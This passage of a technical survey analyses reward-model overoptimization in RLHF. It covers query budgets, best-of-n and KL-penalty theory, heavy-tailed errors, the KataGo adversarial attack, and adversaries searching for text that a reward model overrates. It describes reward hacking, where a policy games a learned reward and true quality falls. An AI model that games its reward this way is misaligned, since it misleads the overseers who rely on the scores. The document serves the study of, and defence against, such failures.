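Wang, Lee and colleagues restricted the prompts on which the policy could query the reward model. They took the RLHF prompts from the reward model's own training data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse. They also removed prompts about mathematics and competitive programming, where they trusted the reward model less than an automatic check of the answer. In an early experiment that kept the mathematics prompts, performance on a competition-mathematics benchmark dropped by 2%. Even when the prompts come from the reward model's training data, the policy's responses can drift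 away from anything in that data.

Amazon's developers made fewer calls and collected no new labels. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes eight stages of training, the last of which is RLHF. For that stage, the developers used a publicly available reward model with 8 billion parameters and 75,815 prompts from a public preference dataset, but did not train on the dataset's human labels. They released the policy from iteration 29. Each step in earlier stages used 4,096 to 8,192 responses. If the RLHF stage used batches of similar size, there were roughly 119,000 to 238,000 reward calls over the 29 iterations.

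Chang and colleagues put RLHF last. They ordered the training stages largely by how easily a policy could game the reward, so that the policy would spend the least time optimizing the most vulnerable one. The small query budget is therefore meant to limit reward gaming as well as save resources. Nvidia instead ran RLHF first, because it made responses shorter and less repetitive, which helped the later stages.

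*Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a small run that trained an AI judge. The run lasted 500 steps, each with 16 prompts and eight responses per prompt, for 64,000 responses in total. Part of the reward came from a frozen network trained on 10,000 examples written by another model. A policy can therefore train against a learned reward for which people directly supplied no labels.

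These totals are all for a reward model that stays fixed during the run. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, describes an online method, developed to save labels, that updates the reward model at every step. In each step, the policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 prompts, and a rater compares two of the responses to each prompt. The reward model learns from these 64 labels. The policy then writes 16 responses to each of 64 more prompts, which get no labels. One step therefore involves 2,048 scored responses and 64 labels, or 32 scores per label.

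Their conventional baseline collects all its labels first and then scores two responses per prompt, or about two scores per label. The ratio of scores to labels is thus largely a design choice. A larger reward model replaced the human rater in these experiments, so the figures show how the training loop works but are little guide to what a company would pay people to do.

None of the individual runs above made a million calls to a learned reward model, except possibly runs of the online method. At 32 scores per label, that method would pass a million calls after about 31,000 labels.

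### Automatic checkers

Larger batches are common in training that doesn't use a reward model. At each step of Chang and colleagues' coding stage, the policy wrote 64 responses to each of 128 prompts, or 8,192 in total. This is the same number per step as in the worked example, and 1,000 such steps would take 8.2 million calls to a program that runs and tests the code. For mathematics, developers can compare the final answer to a known solution.

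A checker can also reward bad work, for instance when its tests miss a bug, but that error comes from the tests someone wrote, not from extrapolating human choices. Adding calls to checkers and calls to reward models together would exaggerate how heavily a run had optimized against a model of human judgment.

Chang and colleagues used an AI judge, a language model with a written list of criteria, to score 4,096 responses per step in their instruction-following stage. This judge is somewhere in between, because it is a learned network but no one had fitted it to labels for the purpose. The researchers saw no serious exploitation, which they attributed to the task being close to what the policy could already do.

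### Why people judge so few responses

The policy needs 500 passes through its network to write a 500-token response, one for each token (a word or part of a word), while the reward model needs only one pass to score it. *RLHFSpec* (2025) reports that writing responses takes more than 68% of RLHF's running time. Developers would save little time by querying the reward model less often.

Each extra query to a person takes time and costs money. Suppose a team of 40, about as many contractors as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, judged every response in the example with 8.2 million calls, at one minute per response. Each step would take the team almost three and a half hours, and the hardware would sit idle while they worked. All 1,000 steps would take about 3,400 hours, or more than a year and a half of full-time work. At Lambert's price of at least about $1 per judgment, the total would exceed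 $8 million.

This argument is weaker for a single run of InstructGPT's size, because the same team could judge 256,000 responses in under three weeks. But developers usually train more than once to try different settings and model sizes. Each run produces new responses, which people would have to judge if there were no reward model to score them.

Raters also disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their labelers agreed on 72.6% of comparisons, and that a second group, who had supplied no training data, agreed on 77.3%. If all comparisons were equally hard and raters made independent errors, 72.6% agreement would mean that each rater sided with the majority view about 84% of the time. A vote among three raters would match that view about 93% of the time, but would cost three times as much. To save money, OpenAI had only one contractor label most comparisons.

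In a test with five groups of labelers, reward models predicted the choices of labelers in their training data 72.4% of the time and the choices of other labelers 69.6% of the time. On ordinary responses, a reward model predicted a labeler's choice about as well as another labeler would have. The test provides little evidence about responses that a policy has optimized for a high score, because the labelers were mostly comparing output from models that had not been trained with RLHF.

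More human queries wouldn't necessarily have fixed InstructGPT's errors. The model tended to hedge, sometimes giving several possible answers to a question with one fairly clear answer. Ouyang and colleagues suspect this came partly from their instructions, which told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. More labels collected under the same instructions would probably have reinforced the hedging.

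### The Go attack in the same units

A game of Go and a response in RLHF are both episodes, because in each the learner gets its main reward at the end. The final cyclic attack on KataGo and Nvidia's RLHF run had similar numbers of episodes, at 1.01 million games and 819,200 responses, but very different numbers of network calls.

Before each move, the adversary searched 600 positions, or nodes. Assume that it made 125 moves per game. Then the total is

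$$1.01 \times 10^6 \times 125 \times 600 \approx 7.6 \times 10^{10}$$

or about 76 billion search nodes. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate, since Wang and colleagues don't give an average game length. Their training figures support the assumption, though. The adversary trained for 545 million steps, one position at a time, and used each position at most four times. That implies about 135 of its own moves per game, which would raise the total to 82 billion.

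Roughly half of these nodes are the adversary's own turns, which need no call to KataGo. KataGo's software also stores earlier results, which typically saves 20% to 50% of a search's work. Allowing for both, the adversary's search probably made between 10 and 100 billion calls to KataGo's network, or tens of thousands per game, compared with one score per response in RLHF.

KataGo's own search adds to this. At the final setting of 131,072 visits per move, a game of 125 moves took KataGo about 16 million visits. Fewer than 5,000 such games would use as many visits as the adversary's search did over a million games. Each call to KataGo's network also took about 48 times as much compute as a call to the adversary's much smaller one. Most of the attack's compute therefore went into running KataGo.

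### Shares of compute

The passing trick took only about 0.1% of KataGo's training compute, but its 92,000 games required about 7 billion search nodes, assuming the same game length. The percentage is small because KataGo learned from 2.9 billion positions and had searched most of them with 1,000 or 1,500 visits, for a total of 3 to 4 trillion network calls. If the cyclic attack used 10% to 14% of that total, it made about 400 billion calls, including those in KataGo's own search.

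A similar calculation for RLHF gives a very different ratio. As a rule of thumb, training a network takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token. InstructGPT's reward model had 6 billion parameters and made one training pass over at most 299,000 responses, each at most about 2,000 tokens long including its prompt. Its training therefore took no more than 0.25 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is a quadrillion operations per second for a day. Training the largest policy against it took 60 petaflop/s-days, more than 200 times as much. That figure includes extra updates on ordinary text, which could account for most of it. But even if the RLHF updates took only a tenth of the total, they would still have used over 20 times as much compute as the reward model's training.

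Nvidia's reward model was much larger than its policies, which had 8 and 14 billion parameters, yet the result is similar. Scoring a text takes about a third as much computation as training on it. Training the reward model for one pass through 82,000 pairs, or 164,000 responses, therefore took about as much computation as scoring 492,000 responses of the same length. The RLHF run scored 819,200 responses, which took about 1.7 times as much computation as training the reward model, not counting the computation for writing the responses and updating the policy.

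| Run | Episodes | Network calls | Human labels | Compute relative to the target's training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go, passing trick | 92,000 games | About 7 billion | None | About 0.1% |
| Go, final cyclic attack | 1.01 million games | About 76 billion in the adversary's search, perhaps 400 billion in all | None | 10% to 14% |
| InstructGPT, largest policy | 256,000 responses | 256,000 | 33,207 rankings of 4 to 9 responses | Over 200 times, without pretraining |
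| *Nemotron-Cascade* | 819,200 responses | 819,200 | About 46,000 pairs, plus 36,000 generated ones | Over 1.7 times, without pretraining |

For the Go runs, the network calls include those to the adversary's own network. For RLHF, they include only calls to the reward model.

The last column depends heavily on what counts as training the target. Both reward models began as language models pretrained on a huge amount of text. If pretraining compute grows in proportion to a model's size, then GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days imply about 125 for a model with 6 billion parameters. With pretraining included, the InstructGPT run would have used about half as much compute as training its target, instead of 200 times as much. The ratio would be tiny for Nvidia's reward model, which started from a general-purpose model with 72 billion parameters.

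There is a case for leaving pretraining out of a share of compute, since including it hides how little of a reward model's training concerned human preferences. All of KataGo's compute went into learning Go, while a reward model learns what people prefer mainly from the comparisons at the end. But pretraining does seem to affect how easily a policy can exploit the reward model, and a share that leaves it out misses this. Wang, Lee and colleagues fitted reward models with between 7 and 72 billion parameters to preference data. The larger ones handled unfamiliar responses better, while the smaller ones scored responses more on style than on overall quality.

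## Theory: how samples, divergence and labels limit exploitation

Best-of-n draws every response from the same unchanged model, so how much it can optimize is strictly limited and easy to calculate. This is harder to calculate for reinforcement learning, because the model changes as it trains.

### What best-of-n can reach

We can arrange all the responses a model could write to a prompt along a line from 0 to 1, from lowest to highest reward model score, giving each response a length equal to its probability. Drawing a response then means picking a uniformly random point on the line. Best-of-n picks $n$ points and keeps the rightmost. The probability that all $n$ points fall to the left of a position $u$ is $u^n$, so the rightmost point has density $nu^{n-1}$, whereas a single random point has density 1.

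The ratio of these densities is never more than $n$. No response is therefore more than $n$ times as likely under best-of-n as under the original model, and the same cap applies to any group of responses, such as all those that use a certain trick. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, give the exact probability of a response $y$ when no two responses have the same score:

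$$\pi^{(n)}(y) = F_{\le}(y)^n - F_{<}(y)^n$$

Here $F_{\le}(y)$ is the probability that a single draw scores no higher than $y$, and $F_{<}(y)$ is the probability that it scores lower than $y$. Only the order of the scores matters, so a response that ranks first by a wide margin has no advantage over one that barely ranks first.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of the density ratio:

$$\int_0^1 nu^{n-1}\log\left(nu^{n-1}\right)du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

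Each tenfold increase in samples adds only about 2.3 nats once $n$ is large.

| Samples per prompt | KL divergence in nats | Chance of drawing a one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.1% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 5.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 63% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula, which many papers treat as exact, is only an upper limit. If a model can give just two answers, each half the time, the true divergence never exceeds 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is. The formula's error is at most $2n(n-1)\delta$, where $\delta$ is the probability of the model's most likely response, and is usually negligible for long answers. With 1,000 samples and no response more likely than one in a billion, the formula is off by at most 0.002 nats.

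The last column of the table follows from a simple argument. If the original model writes an exploit with probability $q$, it fails to write it in all $n$ draws with probability $(1-q)^n$. The chance of at least one appearance is therefore

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

If the exploit gets the top score whenever it appears, this is also the probability that best-of-n returns it. For $q$ = one in a million and $n$ = 1,000, that probability is 0.1%. A service that answers 1,000 prompts this way draws a million responses, so there is a 63% chance that at least one user gets the exploit.

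### How reinforcement learning gets further

In reinforcement learning, a high-scoring sample raises the chance of drawing something similar next time. Doubling a response's probability twenty times would take it from one in a million to near certainty, but the response has to be sampled first. If its probability stayed at one in a million until then, a run of 256,000 responses, like InstructGPT's, would have a 23% chance of including it, and a run of 819,200, like Nvidia's, would have a 56% chance.

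The optimizer may not need to sample the final exploit at the start if milder versions of it also score above average. Suppose the lengths of a model's answers are normally distributed with a mean of 200 words and a standard deviation of 50, and the reward model gives extra credit for every word. A 600-word answer is eight standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-n would need about $10^{15}$ draws for an even chance of producing one. Reinforcement learning can start by reinforcing the 250-word answers the model already writes, then the 300-word answers that become common as a result, and so on until the average is 600 words. By then, the change in length alone accounts for 32 nats of KL divergence from the original model.

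A rare success does not always become common in this way. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied small language models that had learned a puzzle game from 9 million recorded games. In the game, a key usually opens a chest, but after it fails twice, the player should switch to a hammer. The researchers controlled how often the recorded games showed this switch. They then trained the models by reinforcement learning on groups of attempts at the same puzzle, rewarding each attempt according to how it compared with the rest of its group.

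When the recorded games showed the switch in one of 23 such decisions, nine of ten runs with small groups learned it. None of 90 runs learned it when it appeared in one of 232 decisions or fewer. Training cut the small probability the models had given the hammer by a quarter to a half, because it kept rewarding the key. The best predictor of success was the expected number of groups in which at least one attempt switched and won. When that number was about 35, a run had even odds of learning the switch. With four to eight times the original budget, 15 of 20 runs learned the one-in-232 switch.

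The figure of 35 depends on the training recipe and probably doesn't carry over to RLHF. In the puzzle, a group in which every attempt fails provides no training signal, whereas a reward model gives different scores to almost any set of responses. Many algorithms also divide rewards by their spread within the group, which Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues did not do in their main runs. *Beyond Variance* (2026) explains that dividing by the spread gives rare successes extra weight. With pass-or-fail rewards, a single success among 16 attempts gets an advantage of about 3.9, while eight successes get 1 each.

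The KL penalty limits how far amplification should go. If $\pi_0$ is the original model, $r$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The best possible policy multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ and then divides by a constant $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1:

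$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

We can check this by writing the objective in terms of $\pi^*$, which gives $\beta\log Z - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi = \pi^*$.

Unlike best-of-n, this policy depends on the size of the scores. Suppose a one-in-a-million exploit scores 10 points higher than every other response, and the others all score the same. With $\beta = 1$, the exploit's weight grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so the exploit makes up 2% of the optimal policy's responses. Halving $\beta$ raises that share to 99.8%. Best-of-n with 1,000 samples returns the exploit 0.1% of the time, regardless of $\beta$.

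*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) uses the same formula to study a model's habit of agreeing with its user. A behavior becomes more common under the optimal policy exactly when it correlates with the weight $e^{r/\beta}$ among the original model's responses. If the original model always or never shows the behavior, there is no such correlation, so training cannot make the behavior more common.

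A response with zero original probability stays at zero under both methods, because best-of-n never draws it and the KL-regularized formula multiplies zero by a finite number. Language models normally give every string of tokens a nonzero probability, so zeros arise mainly when developers set the sampler to discard unlikely tokens.

Actual training doesn't follow the ideal formula exactly, because each update changes weights that affect many responses at once. In one of Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues' runs, the model never tried switching tools for one of the nine obstacles, yet its probability of doing so rose by 93 percentage points. Training on the other eight had given it a general habit of switching.

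Best-of-n sampling and ideal training with a KL penalty can produce very similar policies. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies a variant of best-of-n that draws a random number of samples. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the variant's KL divergence from the original model is within 0.007 nats of the optimal policy's at the same average score. Larger differences come from step-by-step training and from reward models that give a few responses extreme scores.

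### How much optimization the labels can support

Neither formula takes account of how many labels went into the reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived a limit that depends on both the labels and the divergence. In their simplified model, the gold rewards of possible responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. Labelers compare $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without any knowledge of their rewards, and the optimized policy may move at most $K$ nats from the original model on average. If $\Delta$ is the policy's expected gold reward minus the original model's, then

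$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

One half of the proof does not use the labels. The original model's choice of response does not depend on the gold rewards, so the reward $R$ of its choice has a normal distribution around $\mu$. A standard inequality bounds the new policy's average of any quantity $f$ by $K$ plus the logarithm of the original model's average of $e^f$. Setting $f = t(R-\mu)$ with $t > 0$ gives $t\Delta \le K + t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives the tightest limit, yields $\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}$.

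The other half doesn't depend on divergence. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, and on average at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to the prompt. The labels contain no information about responses that weren't compared, so choosing one of those earns $\mu$ on average. The policy can't do better than choose the best relevant response that was compared. The best of $m$ draws from a normal distribution exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ on average, and allowing for one fallback option replaces $m$ with $1+2pM$.

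Both halves of the result still hold when labelers make random errors. Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and policies that come within a constant factor of the limit, so no proof could lower it by more than that factor.

Extra labels raise the policy's maximum gain only slightly, because the number of labels enters through a logarithm and then a square root. Suppose 1% of responses are relevant to a typical prompt. With 100,000 labels, $\log(1+2pM)$ is 7.6 and the maximum gain is $3.90\sigma$. With a million labels, the logarithm is 9.9 and the maximum gain is $4.45\sigma$, 14% higher. At about a dollar per label, the low end of Lambert's estimate, the extra labels cost 900,000 dollars. Best-of-n would also have to go from about 5,400 samples per prompt to 54,000 to use up the larger divergence budget. If the developer limits the policy's divergence to 5 nats, the maximum gain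 is $3.16\sigma$ with either dataset.

To test the formula, the researchers used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to supply both the labels and the gold scores. They trained reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 labels. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and found the value of $n$ at which best-of-n reached its highest average gold reward.

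For the smallest reward model, the predicted curve, $a+b\sqrt{\log M}$, explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak. Curves based on $\sqrt{M}$ and $M$ explained 80.3% and 57.1%. A $\log M$ curve did almost as well as the predicted one, at 99.0%, and slightly better when random noise changed about a third of the labels. The experiment therefore strongly supports the claim that additional labels bring steeply diminishing returns, but it is weaker evidence for the exact formula. For the larger models, $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit best, explaining 98.9% and 97.2% of the variation with noise-free labels.

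Aouad and colleagues increased the number of labels by adding prompts, always with 300 comparisons per prompt, so they did not test denser labeling of the same prompts. They imitated KL-regularized training by reweighting the 8,192 responses according to $e^{r/\beta}$, without training a policy. This leaves out the step-by-step amplification that lets reinforcement learning reach responses outside the original sample. (Gao and colleagues, whose measurements come in the next section, did train policies.)

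The theorem limits how much a policy can improve, but is less informative about how much worse it can get. In the simplified model, responses that nobody compared are average in expectation, so a policy that wrongly favors them only falls back to the original model's quality. But real reward models may overrate responses that are much worse than average.

### Light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors

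The damage a policy can do depends partly on how often the reward model makes extreme errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the reward model's score as true quality plus an error. They call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $t$ eventually falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The normal distribution is light-tailed because very large values are extremely rare.

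With heavy tails, a policy can reach an enormous average score at almost no cost in KL divergence. Suppose the original model's responses score above some high threshold $t$ with probability $P(t)$. Raising that probability to $c/t$ adds roughly $c$ or more to the average score. The cost in nats is about

$$\frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{P(t)}$$

With $c = 10$ and a heavy tail $P(t)=1/t^2$, exploitation at a threshold of 1,000 requires a divergence of about 0.09 nats. At a threshold of a million, the policy needs to produce the extreme response only once in 100,000 times, and the divergence falls below 0.0002 nats. For a standard normal distribution, where $P(t)$ is close to $e^{-t^2/2}$, the divergence is about $ct/2$, or 5,000 nats at a threshold of 1,000. Raising the threshold therefore reduces the divergence that exploitation requires under the heavy tail and increases it under the normal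 distribution.

In the heavy-tailed case, the policy behaves like the original model nearly all the time, so true quality hardly changes while the average score can grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. They also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty lets the optimal policy reach any level of quality.

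Such policies exist, but training may not find them. Kwa and colleagues expect that under an ordinary KL penalty, both the score and the divergence will grow, and true quality may also improve. They see more danger when developers cap the divergence or hold it near a target by repeatedly adjusting the penalty.

Best-of-n is less exposed because it can raise the probability of any output at most $n$-fold. In the example above, scores over a million originally have a probability of one in a trillion, which 1,000 samples can raise to at most one in a billion. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved a general version in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*. If the tail of the scores falls at least as fast as $e^{-t^\theta}$, apart from constants, the average score under best-of-n grows no faster than $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$, even for heavy tails,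 where $\theta$ is below 1.

The reward models that researchers have tested look light-tailed on ordinary text. Kwa and colleagues drew 16,000 responses from a chat model and found that their scores from Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, were roughly normally distributed. Zhang and colleagues likewise describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts.

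Zhang and colleagues had to create heavy tails to study them, for instance by raising the magnitude of each score to the eighth power. Under a KL penalty, the gold reward, which came from a stronger reward model, rose and then collapsed. It stayed much steadier under a penalty that weighs large probability ratios more heavily. Raising the scores to a power in this way preserves their order, so it would not have affected best-of-n.

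### When more samples start to hurt

A limit on the average score doesn't guarantee good answers, and best-of-n can return worse responses as $n$ grows. Let $Q(u)$ be the average true quality of responses at point $u$ on the line of ranked scores. The average quality under best-of-n is then

$$V(n) = \int_0^1 Q(u)\,nu^{n-1}\,du$$

As $n$ grows, nearly all the weight moves to the far right of the line. A reward model can rank most responses correctly and still do badly here if it is inaccurate at the very highest scores.

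*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the case where true quality has an upper limit and the errors are independent of it. With normally distributed errors, quality keeps improving toward the maximum. With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off below the maximum. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually returns to the original model's average, because a large error can give almost any response an extreme score.

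A test may use too few samples to show the decline. In simulations with up to 512 samples, quality clearly declined when errors had very heavy tails. With a milder heavy-tailed distribution, quality was still improving at 512, although the theory predicts an eventual decline there too. Gui and colleagues also prove that a flaw affecting only the top fraction $\delta$ of scores can change $V(n)$ by at most $1-(1-\delta)^n$ times the range of possible quality. The factor $1-(1-\delta)^n$ is also the probability of drawing a rare exploit at least once in $n$ samples. A flaw in the top millionth therefore has almost no effect at 1,000 samples but can dominate at several million.

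Even normally distributed errors can cause a decline if scores vary more among bad responses than among good ones. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers questions with right and wrong answers. If right answers have the higher mean score, $\mu_c > \mu_w$, but wrong answers have the larger spread, $\sigma_w > \sigma_c$, the best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at roughly

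$$n^* = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

If the means differ by 1 and the spreads are 1.0 and 1.3, this puts the crossover at about 260 samples. Reducing the larger spread to 1.2 moves the crossover to about 270,000. A small error in estimating the spread can therefore lead to a wrong judgment about whether a value of $n$ is safe.

Khalaf and colleagues call the point at which true quality peaks the hacking threshold. They compare best-of-n to an auction, where the winner is often the bidder who most overestimated the item's value. In their analysis, true quality changes direction at most once, from rising to falling or the reverse. Gui and colleagues' result is weaker, since it allows $V(n)$ as many turning points as $Q(u)$ has. A developer can be sure that quality won't recover after its first decline only if $Q(u)$ has a single peak. Locating the threshold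 also takes gold scores for a sample of responses, which are usually the main expense.

Such declines do occur with real reward models. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) used best-of-n on a set of grade-school mathematics problems, where accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% at 512 samples. On a harder mix of reasoning tasks, accuracy fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. Penalizing unusual responses reduced both declines.

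In public data covering five kinds of task, Gui and colleagues found few such failures, all of which involved writing code. But the data had only 32 responses per prompt, too few to reveal flaws that take hundreds of samples to find.

### Coverage

The original model also limits how useful optimization can be, because it has to write good responses often enough for the optimizer to find them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure this by coverage. For a desirable policy $\pi^*$, which need not be the KL-regularized optimum, they define

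$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

If the original model gives good responses 1% of the time, and $\pi^*$ gives only those responses, in the same relative proportions, then $C = 100$. A higher $C$ means worse coverage.

They measure the reward model's accuracy by $\varepsilon^2$, its average squared error on responses from the original model. The difference in true quality between $\pi^*$ and best-of-n is then at most, leaving out constants and a logarithm,

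$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$$

The first term shrinks with more samples because a good response is more likely to be among them. The second term comes from the $n$-fold cap and grows with $n$. Since no response becomes more than $n$ times as likely, the average squared error grows by at most a factor of $n$, so the typical error is at most $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$.

If $C = 10$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and true quality lies between 0 and 1, the limit on the loss is about 1.03 at 10 samples, 0.20 at 100 and 0.33 at 1,000. By 10,000 samples it is back at 1, which guarantees nothing because the loss can't exceed 1 anyway. The limit is lowest at around 160 samples, but a developer who doesn't know $C$ and $\varepsilon$ can't calculate that number.

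Huang and colleagues count one query as drawing a response and seeing both its score and its probability under the original model. They prove that for any method that uses such queries, in some cases the loss is at least $\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, no matter how many queries the method makes. Best-of-n can't always get close to this minimum. Their alternative limits how strongly selection favors the highest scores. It gets close to the minimum, and its guarantee does not weaken as $n$ grows.

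### Assumptions that fail for a deliberate adversary

All these limits assume that responses come from the original model or from a policy penalized for diverging from it. They don't apply to someone who can submit any text to a reward model. Kwa and colleagues searched directly for text that Starling would score highly, and their best result had a probability of about $e^{-1340}$ under the chat model. A policy that used this text in 1% of its responses would diverge from the chat model by 13 nats to raise its average score by only about 0.02. RLHF would therefore be unlikely to find the text, but an attacker could paste it in.

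Average accuracy is also poor protection against an adversary. Huang and colleagues' $\varepsilon^2$ can be tiny even if the reward model is badly wrong about one response, provided the original model almost never writes it. The light tails that Kwa and colleagues observed have the same weakness, because they describe errors on sampled text, and a deliberate search may find errors that 16,000 samples would never contain.

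Several of the hopeful results assume that errors are independent of true quality, but an adversary looks for bad responses with high scores. Kwa and colleagues doubt that independence holds even in ordinary RLHF. Aouad and colleagues' model similarly assumes that unlabeled responses are average in expectation, but an adversary who knows which kinds of response the labelers never compared can choose the worst of them.

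The adversary that beat KataGo was free of most of these constraints. It had no penalty for playing strangely and needed no labels, so it was limited mainly by how many games it could play and how much compute it could use to search them.

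## Experiments with simulated preferences: best-of-n against reinforcement learning

In theory, too much optimization can lower true quality, but finding the point where this happens takes measurements. Researchers have to judge responses at many stages of optimization, and detecting small differences in average quality takes many judgments. In 2022, Gao and colleagues made this affordable by using a large reward model in place of human raters. Most later experiments on overoptimization follow their method.

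### The original experiment

The gold reward came from InstructGPT's reward model, which has 6 billion parameters. A GPT-3 model wrote pairs of responses to the same prompts, and the gold model labeled 100,000 of these pairs, always marking the response with the higher gold score as better. Gao and colleagues set aside 10,000 pairs for testing and used the other 90,000 to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

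They then optimized a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one experiment about the penalty itself. Best-of-n used up to 60,000 samples per prompt, which corresponds to a KL divergence of about 10 nats. They shifted all scores so that the original policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance of one.

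With both methods, the gold reward rose and then fell while the proxy's score kept climbing. The curves have different shapes. If $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the original policy, the gold reward approximately follows

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

Each method has its own values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$. Dividing by $d$ gives the average gain per unit of distance. Under best-of-n this average starts at $\alpha$ and drops by $\beta$ with each further unit. Under reinforcement learning it drops by $\beta$ only when $d$ grows by a factor of about 2.7, and $\alpha$ is the gain at a distance of 1. (The second formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.)

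We find the peaks by setting the derivatives to zero. For best-of-n, this gives $\alpha - 2\beta d = 0$, so $d = \alpha/2\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it gives $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta = 0$, so $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance at the peak | $\alpha/2\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
| Gold reward at the peak | $\alpha^2/4\beta$ | $\beta e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ |
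| Distance at which the whole gain is lost | $\alpha/\beta$ | $e^{\alpha/\beta}$ |

(A caption in the paper calls $\alpha/2\beta$ the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

Some made-up values show the scale. With $\alpha = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.2$, best-of-n peaks at a gold reward of 0.8 and a divergence of 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, reinforcement learning peaks at a gold reward of 0.9 and a divergence of 20 nats. Because $\beta$ is in the exponent, a small reduction in it has a large effect. Reducing it from 0.2 to 0.15 would move the reinforcement learning peak to 106 nats and raise the gold reward there to 1.5.

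Gao and colleagues link $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to different kinds of error. Suppose a proxy's score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Selecting for a high score then partly selects for noise. If the noise has half the variance of true quality, only two thirds of any gain in score is a gain in quality. Such noise makes the gold reward rise more slowly than the proxy's score, an effect Gao and colleagues see in $\alpha$, but it can't make the gold reward fall. They attribute the fall, and therefore most of $\beta$, to responses unlike anything in the proxy's training data.

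Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both methods. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $\alpha$ fitted proxies of every size, so a larger proxy mainly delayed the decline.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They found no satisfactory formula, however, for the proxies' own scores.

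### Equal divergence, equal score and equal reward calls

At equal KL divergence, reinforcement learning looks like a much weaker optimizer than best-of-n. It needs far more divergence both to reach its peak and to do damage. Doubling the number of samples in best-of-n adds at most 0.7 nats. In the PPO runs, divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so doubling the steps quadrupled it. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare how much different methods have optimized. A limit of 10 nats that is safe for one method therefore may not suit the other.

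The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy score. Early on, reinforcement learning gains less gold reward than best-of-n for the same increase in the proxy's score. Later it overtakes best-of-n and reaches a higher peak. This is probably the fairer comparison, since both methods optimize the proxy's score.

The number of reward calls is the natural measure for comparing query budgets, but Gao and colleagues don't state how many calls their PPO runs made. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning on a learned reward model for text using the same number of calls for each.

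Their measurements allow a rough estimate of how much overshooting reduces the gain. If divergence grows with the square of the number of steps, then $d$ grows in proportion to the steps, and so to the reward calls. By the fitted curve, a PPO run that makes 2.7 times as many calls as the best run would lose its entire gain. Best-of-n can overshoot much further before that happens. In the made-up example, its gain peaks at 150 samples per prompt and doesn't fall to zero until about 24 million.

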